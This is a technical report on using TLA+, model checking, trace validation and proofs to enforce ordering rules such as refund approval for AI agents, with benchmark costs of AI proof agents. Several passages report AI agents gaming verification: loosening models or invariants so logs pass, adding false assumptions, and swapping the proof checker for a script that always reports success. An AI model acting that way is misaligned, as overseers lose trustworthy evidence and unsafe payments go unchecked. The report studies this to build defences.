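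Of the 55 combinations of check and protocol, 35 failed, 10 passed, and the other 10 didn't apply or were outside the study. The list of TLC runs shows only 24 violated invariants for the five separate protocols, so some of the 35 failures probably came from gaps in the protocols' documents rather than from counterexamples.

Twelve of the 35 also failed in real software, according to the paper's main tally. Its summary of the software tests marks 20 as failing at both levels, and the additional eight are six for the Agent Client Protocol and two for ANP. The paper doesn't explain the difference, so 12 is the safer figure. Some of the 80 tests inspected source code instead of replaying a failure, and found nothing that could enforce a requirement, which is good evidence that a control is missing.

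Software can be better or worse than its specification. MCP requires servers to sanitise tool output, but its official library did not sanitise it. In another check, the MCP model failed, but the web transport layer, which the model left out, protected the real software.

The two papers also describe ANP differently. The March paper expands the name as "Agent Negotiation Protocol" and treats it as the least mature of the five. The June paper expands it as "Agent Network Protocol" and credits it with the strongest built-in security mechanisms. The papers cite different documents, so they may have modelled different protocols. Anyone who relies on a model made from a document should check which document and version were used.

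The June study also modelled eight pairs of protocols, each joined by a bridge, software that carries data between them. The pairs failed 30 of 43 security requirements. In some cases, an agent gained more authority than anyone had granted it. In others, a request lost its consent requirement when it moved to a protocol that handled consent differently, or the bridge acted without leaving a complete audit record. Verifying an agent's identity didn't prevent these failures, because it doesn't establish what the agent may do or pass on.

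Suppose the refund agent uses one protocol to call the shop's tools and another to ask a partner's agent to make payments. An approval recorded under the first protocol has no effect on the second unless the bridge between them passes it on. The partner could therefore pay an unapproved refund even when both protocols work as designed.

Zheng and colleagues say that these 30 failures appear only when protocols are combined. This is partly true by definition, because requirements about a bridge can't be tested without one. Most of the evidence also comes from models, since the researchers tested real software for only two of the eight pairs. For an engineer, the most important finding is that no protocol assigned responsibility for the bridge, so the shop has to write and check the bridge's rules itself.

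### Validating a refund log

Trace validation starts from the software instead of the model. *Executable JavaScript as a Checkable Specification Language* (2026) calls it the standard answer to whether a specification matches the code. For the refund agent, the engineer first decides which log line stands for which action in the module:

| Log line | When the software writes it | Action in the module |
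|---|---|---|
| `granted R17` | The approval tool has recorded an approval | `Approve(R17)` |
| `confirmed R17` | The checking tool has answered "approved" | `Check(R17)` |
| `paid R17` | The bank has accepted the payment | `Pay(R17)` |
| `withdrawn R17` | The manager's withdrawal has taken effect | `Revoke(R17)` |

The log leaves out refused approvals and checks that find no approval, because neither changes a variable in the module.

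She then restricts the repaired module so that it can take only the steps in the log. Following the method of Cirstea and colleagues, she adds a variable `l` for the current line, which starts at 1:

```
IsEvent(e) == /\ l <= Len(Trace)
              /\ Trace[l].event = e
              /\ l' = l + 1

TraceNext ==
  \/ IsEvent("granted")   /\ Approve(Trace[l].refund)
  \/ IsEvent("confirmed") /\ Check(Trace[l].refund)
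  \/ IsEvent("paid")      /\ Pay(Trace[l].refund)
  \/ IsEvent("withdrawn") /\ Revoke(Trace[l].refund)
```

`Trace` is the log, loaded as a sequence of records. At each step, TLC reads the next line and tries the matching action. If the action's guard is false, TLC can't continue. The log passes if TLC gets through every line. For "granted R17, confirmed R17, paid R17", TLC finds a path of three steps, so the log passes. If a log fails, TLC can show the longest part it matched.

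The verdict is only as good as the log, as these runs of a single refund show:

| What really happened | What the log contains | Result | Is the result right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| approve, check, pay | granted, confirmed, paid | passes | yes |
| approve, check, pay | granted, paid | fails at line 2 | no, a line is missing |
| approve, check, revoke, pay | granted, confirmed, paid | passes | no, a line is missing |
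| approve, check, revoke, pay | granted, confirmed, paid, withdrawn | passes | no, two lines are in the wrong order |
| approve, check, pay, revoke | granted, confirmed, withdrawn, paid | fails at line 4 | no, two lines are in the wrong order |

The third and fourth rows are the dangerous ones, because the agent paid a refund after the manager had withdrawn approval and the log still passed the check. In the third row, the manager's screen may not write to the log. In the fourth, the bank's clock may be a few seconds slow, so sorting the log entries by time makes the payment appear to come before the manager withdrew approval.

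A monitor could read the same log, but it would test only the shop's rule. Trace validation also tests the assumptions behind the model check and the proof. If an accurate log shows "granted R17, paid R17", the agent followed the rule but paid without a check. The payment service therefore lacks a guard that the module assumes, which could lead to a bad payment.

Trace validation also inherits the module's inability to represent a double payment, so a log with two payments of R17 passes.

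### When the log leaves things out

The method of Cirstea and colleagues allows a log to omit some values, which TLC then fills in. This saves work when a value is large or encrypted, but it makes a pass weaker evidence that the software matches the specification. The log passes if the specification allows at least one finite behaviour consistent with the log, whereas refinement would require it to allow every such behaviour.

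Suppose the refund log records only "granted, confirmed, paid", without refund numbers. A faulty agent grants and confirms refund R18, then pays R17. TLC still accepts the log, because the specification allows a run in which all three lines concern R18.

Leaving values out of the log also makes the search larger. For a run of two-phase commit with 16 participants and 90 log lines, TLC explored 91 states when the log recorded every variable, event and argument. When the log recorded only event names, TLC's usual breadth-first search didn't finish within an hour, while a depth-first search explored about 557,000 states. A log with only event names still exposed the fault in the counting version in under a minute.

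A log can fail the check even when the code is correct. When Cirstea and colleagues tested a program of about 500 lines that detects when a distributed computation has finished, the first mismatches arose because the program and the specification divided the work into different steps. The next arose because the specification didn't allow a computer to send a message to itself, which was harmless. They then found a real error, in which the computers kept passing a token after almost all of them had stopped. Since they fixed it, thousands of logs have passed the check.

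The researchers found mismatches in every program they tried, but they had chosen the programs and built the tool themselves. Their most significant case was Microsoft's Confidential Consortium Framework. Engineers wrote a specification by reading the code and corrected it until it matched traces from existing tests. TLC then found serious safety violations in the corrected specification, and new tests based on the counterexamples confirmed that the software had previously unknown faults. Matching the specification to traces had made it realistic enough that its counterexamples were worth testing on the software.

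*Specula* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2026) automates this combination with AI coding agents. The system writes a TLA+ model of existing code, validates it against traces, runs TLC and tries to reproduce each violation in the code. It found 249 bugs in 48 open-source systems. The researchers report no false positives, because they count only bugs that the system reproduced. They had reported 89 to developers, who had confirmed 68.

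An agent that has to make a model pass trace validation can cheat by loosening the model. If a refund log shows a payment without a check, the agent could delete the guard from `Pay` so that the log passes. Cheng and colleagues use model checking to limit this, because a model loose enough to accept anything will usually break an invariant. This fails if the agent also weakens the invariant, so they require the agent to cite evidence for each invariant from code, documents or past bug reports.

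### One run, several abstract traces

To validate a trace, an engineer must know which abstract action each real event represents. A sub-agent can make this ambiguous. For instance, in Barke and Murali's example, the same run keeps or breaks a rule depending on when the log records the release of a resource.

The same thing can happen when the refund agent delegates a payment:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
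| 10:00 | The main agent tells a sub-agent to pay R17, which is approved and checked |
| 10:02 | The manager withdraws the approval |
| 10:03 | The bank accepts the sub-agent's payment |

The log passes if it records `Pay(R17)` when the main agent delegates the payment, but fails if it records `Pay(R17)` when the bank accepts it. Delegating a task takes time, while an action in the module is instantaneous, so someone has to choose which moment to record. The shop's rule is about money leaving the account, so 10:03 is the right time to use here.

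Barke and Murali recommend treating the translation from real runs to abstract traces as a formal object. In practice, the engineer should write the translation down before she sees any results, so that she can't choose whichever version passes. She should also make validation fail on any event that the translation doesn't cover. If she instead filters the log to keep only the four kinds of line in the table, the filter will silently drop a fifth kind that records store credit being issued.

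### Proving that the code refines the specification

A proof about the code can cover every run, whereas replay and trace validation cover only the runs that someone tries. For the refund agent, the engineer would adapt the refinement proof for `PayApproved`, using the shop's code as the more detailed design and a mapping that computes `approved`, `checked` and `paid` from the shop's database. The proof would fail for the code that looks up an approval and then calls the bank, because the approval can disappear before the payment. Such proofs take far more effort than replay or trace validation.

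They also rest on assumptions about everything the proof doesn't cover. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) tested how well such assumptions hold in three research prototypes whose code had machine-checked proofs. IronFleet uses the MultiPaxos protocol to keep several servers in agreement, Verdi uses Raft for the same purpose, and Chapar stores data on several servers.

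The researchers found 16 bugs. Eleven involved the "shim layer", the mostly unverified code that connects the verified part to the network, the disk and the operating system. Two were in specifications and three were in the verification tools. They found no protocol bugs, even though they looked specifically for them and the search took more than eight months.

Several of the bugs would be familiar to the designer of a refund agent:

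- Chapar's proof assumed a reliable network, but the real network could deliver a message twice, and a server would then apply the same update again.
- Verdi erased its old saved state before it had safely written the new one, so a crash between the two steps lost data.
- When a recovering Verdi server couldn't open a file because of a temporary error, it assumed that the file didn't exist and answered as if earlier operations had never happened.
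- IronFleet's specification didn't require each request to take effect only once. The code did remove duplicates, but when the researchers disabled this by changing seven lines, the program still passed verification. The developers disagreed that this was a bug.
- A build tool for IronFleet could report that any program was verified if the underlying prover had crashed.

The absence of protocol bugs in the three verified prototypes is encouraging. In one year of bug reports for four well-known unverified systems, the researchers found 12 protocol bugs, with at least one in each system. They warn against comparing the totals directly, because the unverified systems were larger and had more features and many more users. Three prototypes are also a small sample. Still, the results are consistent with what proofs are supposed to do, which is to protect the parts they cover but not test the assumptions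 around them. IronFleet had the fewest unverified components and no shim-layer bugs.

### The boundaries of an agent system

An agent system has many such boundaries, and these four matter most for an ordering rule:

| Boundary | What the refund module assumes | How the software can differ |
|---|---|---|
| Tool wrappers, which turn the agent's calls into requests to the shop or bank | "Approved" means that an approval exists | A wrapper treats a timeout as "approved", or sends a payment twice |
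| Logs | Every change leaves exactly one line | A crash loses a line, or the software writes the line before a change that then fails |
| Clocks | Events happened in the order that the log shows | Two computers disagree about the time |
| Credentials | Only the payment service can move money | An old access token still works, or another program has a copy |

Fonseca and colleagues built a set of tests for these weak points that detected 13 of their 16 bugs. Some of the tests duplicate and reorder network messages, interrupt disk writes and make system calls fail. An engineer can test the refund agent's wrappers in the same way by dropping the approval tool's response, delivering the bank's response twice or stopping the harness halfway through a payment. She can then validate the logs. She should also remove the approval lookup from a test copy of the payment code and run a payment without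 approval. If validation still passes, either the log or the translation is missing something.

Sending all approvals, withdrawals and payments through one service also helps with clock problems. If the service's database numbers them as it commits them, sorting the log by these numbers avoids the false results in the fourth and fifth rows of the validation table. If an outside bank handles the payments, the shop would number the step that reserves the approval, rather than number the payment.

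Credentials need a different test, because a program that bypasses the payment service may also bypass the log. The engineer can try a token after its session has closed, which would have caught one of the gaps that Zheng and Zhang found. She can also compare the log with the bank statement. A refund on the statement with no matching `paid` line means either the log lost a line or money left by a route the module doesn't include.

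## Choosing tools and estimating the effort

How much work to put into checking and enforcing a rule depends on how much damage a violation would do, how much of the work a tool can automate and how long the rest takes people. A shop could model-check its refund rule, prove it, put a gate in front of the payment tool, validate every log and prove the payment code correct, but few rules justify all of that work.

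### Alternatives to TLA+

TLA+ is a sensible default for specifying the order of an agent's actions because the same specification can be used for model checking, formal proof and trace validation. Each alternative is better than TLA+ at some part of this work.

| Tool | How an engineer expresses the refund rule | What the tool automates | What it leaves to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quint | As a condition on states or steps, as in TLA+, but in a notation that looks like a program | Type checking, random simulation, and searches with Apalache or TLC | Choosing the bounds; moving to another tool for a mechanised proof |
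| Alloy | As a temporal formula, which may include "once" and "since" | A search for counterexamples up to a fixed size, and diagrams of them | Choosing the sizes; avoiding heavy arithmetic |
| P | As a small state machine that watches messages between other state machines | Running the model under many different message orders | Modelling the surroundings; judging whether it tried enough orders |
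| Spin | As an LTL formula about a set of processes | An exhaustive search of a finite model | Keeping the model finite; writing the rule separately for each refund |
| Lean with Veil | As an invariant of a state machine | Sending each step of the induction to a solver | Finding the inductive invariant; proving by hand what the solver can't |
| Isabelle | As a theorem, using the engineer's own definition of a trace | Searching for proofs of individual steps | Almost all of the proof's structure |
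| Dafny | As a condition that must be true before the payment code runs | Checking the code against its conditions with a solver | Loop invariants and other annotations |
| Verus | As a condition on code written in Rust | The same kind of check, for Rust | Annotations; assumptions about code outside the proof |

Quint suits programmers who like the TLA+ approach but dislike its notation. Alloy is most useful while people still disagree about the rule. Since version 6, it has had past-time temporal operators, so an engineer can write the "unrevoked" version of the refund rule almost word for word, without adding a history variable. She can also show the policy's owner the runs that Alloy finds. Doshi and colleagues chose Alloy for their calendar agent.

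Spin accepts LTL formulas directly and works well for a few processes whose steps can interleave in many ways. P is better for services that communicate by messages. Its rule machines resemble the refund automaton, and a team can also run them on logs from its real services. But P's standard checker tries only a sample of the possible message orders, so a pass is weaker evidence than a completed TLC search.

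Veil is worth considering when the team knows from the start that it needs a proof for any number of refunds. If the solver fails on a step, the engineer can finish it in Lean, a general-purpose prover. Isabelle offers similar freedom and has large libraries of existing proofs, but a simple precedence rule doesn't need either.

Dafny and Verus verify the code itself. In Dafny, an engineer can write `requires r in approved` above the payment procedure, and Dafny then rejects any code that might call it without an approval. A language model can still propose an unapproved payment, so the gate has to test the approval at run time. The proof guarantees that no path through the gate skips this test. Dafny's solver automates much of the proof, but Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) acknowledges that users often still must write annotations, which require logic that most developers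 have never studied.

Dafny checks sequential code, so the engineer has to model a manager using another computer to withdraw an approval. Verus can handle concurrent Rust code, and Cheng and colleagues note that it supports temporal reasoning through libraries. Both tools still depend on assumptions about the database and the bank.

### What the work cost before AI assistance

Learning to specify and model-check a design takes weeks. *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (Newcombe et al., 2015) reports that Amazon engineers, from new recruits to the most senior, learned TLA+ from scratch and got useful results in two to three weeks. One error they found in a database design took 35 steps to appear. These engineers were checking designs rather than proving them correct, and they had colleagues to ask for help.

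Chris Hawblitzel and colleagues reported in 2015 that developing the IronFleet method and verifying two systems with it took about 3.7 person-years. They wrote 3.6 lines of proof for each line of code in the main implementation. The ratio rose to 5.4 when they included the safety proofs for the protocols, and to 7.7 when they also counted the liveness proofs.

The best-known figure for proof effort comes from seL4, a small operating-system kernel whose developers proved it correct in Isabelle. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) puts the effort at 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C, or about 23 lines of proof per line of code. In their own 2009 account, Gerwin Klein and colleagues attributed about nine of those person-years to tools and libraries that later projects could reuse. For CompCert, a verified C compiler, Dafny gives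 a ratio of eight to one.

These ratios show that a proof about code has usually been several times longer than the code. They don't transfer directly to a new project, because a line of Isabelle isn't equivalent to a line of Dafny, and an operating-system kernel is much harder to verify than a payment gate.

A proof about a specification takes less work because it doesn't cover the code. Asianet Newsable's *Sonic Turns Consensus Into Math Homework* reports that the blockchain company Sonic Labs spent 14 person-months across five people on a library of machine-checked TLA+ proofs for consensus protocols. That figure is only a rough guide, because it comes from the company itself and the article reads like promotion.

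### What a proof costs with AI assistance

TLAPS-Bench, Cheng and colleagues' collection of proof tasks, gives the best current evidence on proofs in TLA+. It has 265 properties to prove, from 95 specifications. The researchers excluded most of the properties that AI agents had already proved and tested four OpenAI models on the remaining 70, from 12 specifications. The scores therefore describe performance on hard problems. The refund proof would be far easier than a typical problem in that set.

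Each agent received a finished specification, the theorem to prove, both model checkers and TLAPS. Each model attempted every target in three separate runs, and a target counted as proved if any run succeeded. The costs cover all three runs, including the failures. "Max" and "low" are settings for how much reasoning a model does.

| Model and setting | Targets proved, of 70 | Total cost | Cost per proved target | Total agent time |
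|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol, max | 31 (44.3%) | $328.86 | $10.61 | 99 hours |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, low | 25 (35.7%) | $97.75 | $3.91 | 30 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra, max | 30 (42.9%) | $1,086.44 | $36.21 | 67 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, max | 15 (21.4%) | $5,602.15 | $373.48 | 875 hours |
| GPT-6 Luna, max | 7 (10.0%) | $31.11 | $4.44 | 88 hours |

The cost per proved target is the total cost divided by the number of targets proved. It can mislead because a cheap model that proves only the easiest targets looks efficient. Luna's figure is less than half of Sol's at the max setting, but Luna left 63 targets unproved. Sol proved six more targets at max than at low for an extra $231, or about $39 each.

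Individual specifications also differ widely from the average. At max, Sol proved all 15 properties of FLASH, a cache protocol, for about $2.50 each. Eight of them were liveness properties. On the specification of the consensus protocol in Microsoft's Confidential Consortium Framework, it proved one of two properties for a total of $123.55. An engineer can't tell from the average which of these her own specification will resemble.

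Sol proved none of the 18 ZooKeeper targets. Nine of them came from a specification of the protocol and nine from a more detailed specification of the software. The attempts cost only $11.24 at the max setting, and Sol stopped far below its token limit, so the budget wasn't the obstacle. Astra proved three of the 18 for $217.09. No model completed the Wildfire refinement, and Sol's best attempt covered only the runs in which no processor makes a request.

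Cheng and colleagues sorted the failed attempts by all the models into six categories:

| Reason for failure | Attempts |
|---|---|
| The proof was incomplete | 1,455 |
| The agent gave a whole target to an automatic prover without dividing it into steps | 537 |
| The proof had a syntax or semantic error | 31 |
| The checker ran out of time | 21 |
| The agent changed a protected part of the task | 15 |
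| The agent claimed a counterexample that was wrong | 9 |

About 70 per cent of the failures were incomplete proofs, which can look close to success. On OpenAddressing, a specification of a hash table, Astra completed all 50 of its supporting lemmas in one run. But its proof of one target worked only when no two entries compete for the same slot, which is a bit like proving the refund rule only for days when no manager withdraws an approval. Someone following such a project should ask which cases of the main theorem are still unproved, because the number of finished lemmas is a poor guide to that.

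In another failed attempt, Astra used TLC to test a proposed invariant only from the normal initial state, rather than from every state that satisfied the invariant as `TryInit` does for the refund module.

Martin Kleppmann, a computer scientist, argues in *Prediction* (2025) that it matters little if an AI invents a proof, because a proof checker will reject it and the AI will have to try again. He expects this to make verification much cheaper and to make writing the specification the hard part. The argument works only if the agent can't change the assumptions or the checker. Cheng and colleagues caught one agent adding a false assumption and another replacing the proof checker, TLAPS, with a script that always reported success.

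The evidence on code is also improving. In October 2026, RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* reported on a project by Anthropic and the verification company Theorem. Claude turned existing tests into specifications and proved that 239 entry points in 123 open-source libraries would not crash under stated conditions. A separate prover, Rocq, checked the proofs. The work covered single-threaded programs in a simulated Linux environment, so it provides little evidence about a payment service that several agents use at once. "Doesn't crash" is also much easier to specify than "pays only with a live approval".

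### What the price leaves out

Sol's cost of $10.61 per proved target covers only the proof of a theorem that someone has already written. Someone still has to decide whether a manager can withdraw an approval, describe the bank and the crashes, and read the definitions afterwards to check that the theorem means what the shop intended. An hour of an engineer's time on this work costs more than the average proof did.

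The state of the specifications in TLAPS-Bench shows why that time matters. Besides the MongoDB error involving two routers, the 46 problems that Cheng and colleagues found in them included:

- MongoDB's list of variables, `vars`, left out five of the 25. In a TLA+ specification, this lets a supposed stuttering step change the missing variables to anything. If the refund module left `paid` out of `vars`, the specification would allow payments from nowhere. TLC wouldn't show this, because it finds new states from `Next`, but a proof attempt would fail.
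- The property for etcd Raft was itself wrong. It compared a leader's term with the term in which someone created a log entry, when it should have used the term in which the servers committed it. An agent found a counterexample of 47 steps.
- In SlateDB, a storage system, the model allowed a delayed write to hide the loss of data after a clean-up. Astra found the 58-step run that led to it. After the researchers added a check to the model, Astra proved all four properties.
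- In Walgit, another storage system, two branches of a definition overlapped, and the order in which TLC tried them hid a violation. Swapping the branches revealed it.

AI agents helped find some of these errors, so they can reduce the work of reviewing too. People still had to decide what each system should do before they could choose between changing the model and changing the property. Similarly, Metz points out in *Cyber Defence* that someone has to specify how an ordinary application should behave before an AI system can verify it.

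### How well models write specifications

An AI system that could turn the shop's policy into a correct TLA+ module would save much of this work. *SysMoBench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI could write models of eleven real systems from their code. It scored each model on whether its syntax was valid, whether TLC could run it, whether it matched traces from the real system, and whether it satisfied the system's invariants. The AI systems, which date from 2025, did well on small pieces of code such as a spinlock, which lets one thread at a time use a resource, but poorly on large ones such as Raft. Few of the models they wrote matched the code closely.

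*TLA+-Bench* (Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues, July 2026) tested specifications that models wrote from English descriptions. The strongest model wrote valid TLA+ 87 per cent of the time, but its specification was correct only 16 per cent of the time, or 26 per cent when the researchers told it which names the checker expected. Open models were correct at most 1 per cent of the time. Anyone who checks only whether generated specifications parse will therefore accept many incorrect ones.

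A claim that an AI system writes correct TLA+ some percentage of the time means little without details of how correctness was checked. In the evaluation by Bisharat and colleagues, TLC checked the properties named in a reference configuration but used the definitions in the generated module. A model asked for the refund module could therefore pass by defining `PaidIsApproved == TRUE`. A module that never leaves its first state could also pass. When the researchers gave the models the expected names and accepted such passes, 18.7 per cent of specifications counted as correct. When they withheld the names and screened out empty passes, the figure fell to 1.7 per cent.

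A month earlier, eight of the same researchers, including Thiruvathukal, Läufer and Abuhamad, had evaluated 30 models in *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (2026) and concluded that the models needed expert oversight. Models specialised for programming did worse than the others, apparently because they carried over patterns from ordinary programming languages. Both studies come from one group, so neither independently confirms the other.

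Agents that can run TLC and revise their work do better. In TraceFix, every protocol eventually passed after repairs, and Specula's agents wrote models of existing code that were good enough to expose bugs in it. But this loop corrects a model only against the properties and traces it has. If the property lets any approval authorize any payment, every repair will preserve that mistake. For an ordering rule, it is reasonable to have an AI system draft the module and a person write the property and the bad traces it must reject.

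### Deciding how much assurance to buy

An engineer can start with the evidence that takes the least effort to produce and add more only if it could reveal a mistake that the existing evidence would miss. Test traces reveal a badly written rule. A model check covers runs that nobody thought to test, and a proof covers sizes that the model check didn't. Checks on the software reveal where it differs from the model. Every case below also needs a gate, because the evidence above can't stop a bad call.

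The author estimated the effort figures in this table, assuming that the people doing the work already know the tools and get access to systems without unusual delays.

| Case | Level worth buying | Tools | Skills | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One precedence rule on one agent | A tested formula, a small model check and a gate | TLA+ with TLC, or Quint or Alloy; an automaton in the payment service | A software engineer who understands database transactions | 1 to 2 person-weeks |
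| Several agents sharing resources | A model check with crashes and delayed messages, a gate that follows the order of steps, and trace validation | PlusCal with TLC; P or Spin as alternatives | An engineer experienced with concurrent systems, and someone who knows how the services fail | 1 to 3 person-months |
| An authorisation service used by many agents | All of the above, plus a mechanised proof of the specification and perhaps of a small core of the code | TLA+ with TLC and TLAPS; Verus or Dafny for the core | Someone who has completed a mechanised proof before, and an independent reviewer | 3 to 9 person-months, or 1 to 4 person-years with a proof of the code |

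For a single precedence rule on one agent, such as the refund rule, the model check itself takes seconds. Agreeing on what counts as an approval, testing the formula and building the gate take most of the time. Learning TLA+ adds another two to three weeks for someone new to it, based on how long Amazon's engineers needed.

A mechanised proof would add little here unless the shop adds a rule that connects many refunds, such as a daily limit. The main uncertainty in the estimate is how many ways money can leave the account. A shop with one payment service might finish in a week. If staff have connected the agent to a browser, a command line and a store-credit system, closing those routes could take longer than the rest of the work. An outside bank also adds work, because the design then has to handle a crash during a payment.

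**Several agents sharing resources.** The number of agents is a poor guide to the difficulty. In the TraceFix tests, Xia and colleagues found that five agents with 12 message channels could be harder to coordinate than seven agents that shared only locks. An engineer should count the channels and the points where one agent waits for another before estimating the time.

She should also make the gate track each agent's place in the protocol. The TraceFix monitor didn't do this, and some of the monitored runs still got stuck. Xia and colleagues suggest adding a counter that records which step each agent has reached, so that the monitor can reject a message sent too early. They hadn't built this, so its benefit is untested.

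A mechanised proof is usually not worth the effort at this stage, because the team will probably change the protocol as it learns how the agents behave. The main uncertainty in the estimate is how many times the engineer will have to reconcile the model with the logs. Cirstea and colleagues found mismatches in every program they validated, and a mismatch can take anywhere from an hour to several weeks to explain.

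**An authorisation service used by many agents.** A proof is worth the effort when hundreds of agents rely on one service to decide what they may do, because a single ordering error can affect all of them. The service also has to work for any number of agents and permissions, which a bounded check can't establish.

The team should begin with a model check, because a design that fails with two agents isn't worth trying to prove. It can then let an AI agent attempt the proof, using a protected specification and a clean copy of the checker. About $150 per property would be a reasonable first limit, much less than the cost of the staff time needed to discuss whether to try. That limit is this report's own figure, set a little above the $123.55 that Sol spent on the Microsoft protocol. An expert still has to supervise. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, an early test of Claude Code on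 interactive proofs, found that the agent could complete many complex steps alone but needed a person to manage the project.

If the agent stalls, the team should look at the design before raising the budget. Cheng and colleagues explain that ZooKeeper's software can bring a server up to date by sending missing entries, deleting conflicting ones or copying a snapshot. Each method adds steps after which the invariant must still hold. An authorisation service with one procedure for withdrawing permissions will be easier to prove correct than one with four.

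Whether to prove the code as well depends mainly on how often it changes. The upper estimate of four person-years is close to the effort IronFleet took. The work may take far less with AI assistance, but nobody has published a comparable figure for a service of this kind. The largest uncertainty is whether the team will find an inductive invariant, which it can't know in advance. The team can limit this risk by moving the check on whether an agent may take an action now into a small component that rarely changes. It can then prove that component and test the database and network code around it, where Fonseca and colleagues found most of the bugs in verified systems.
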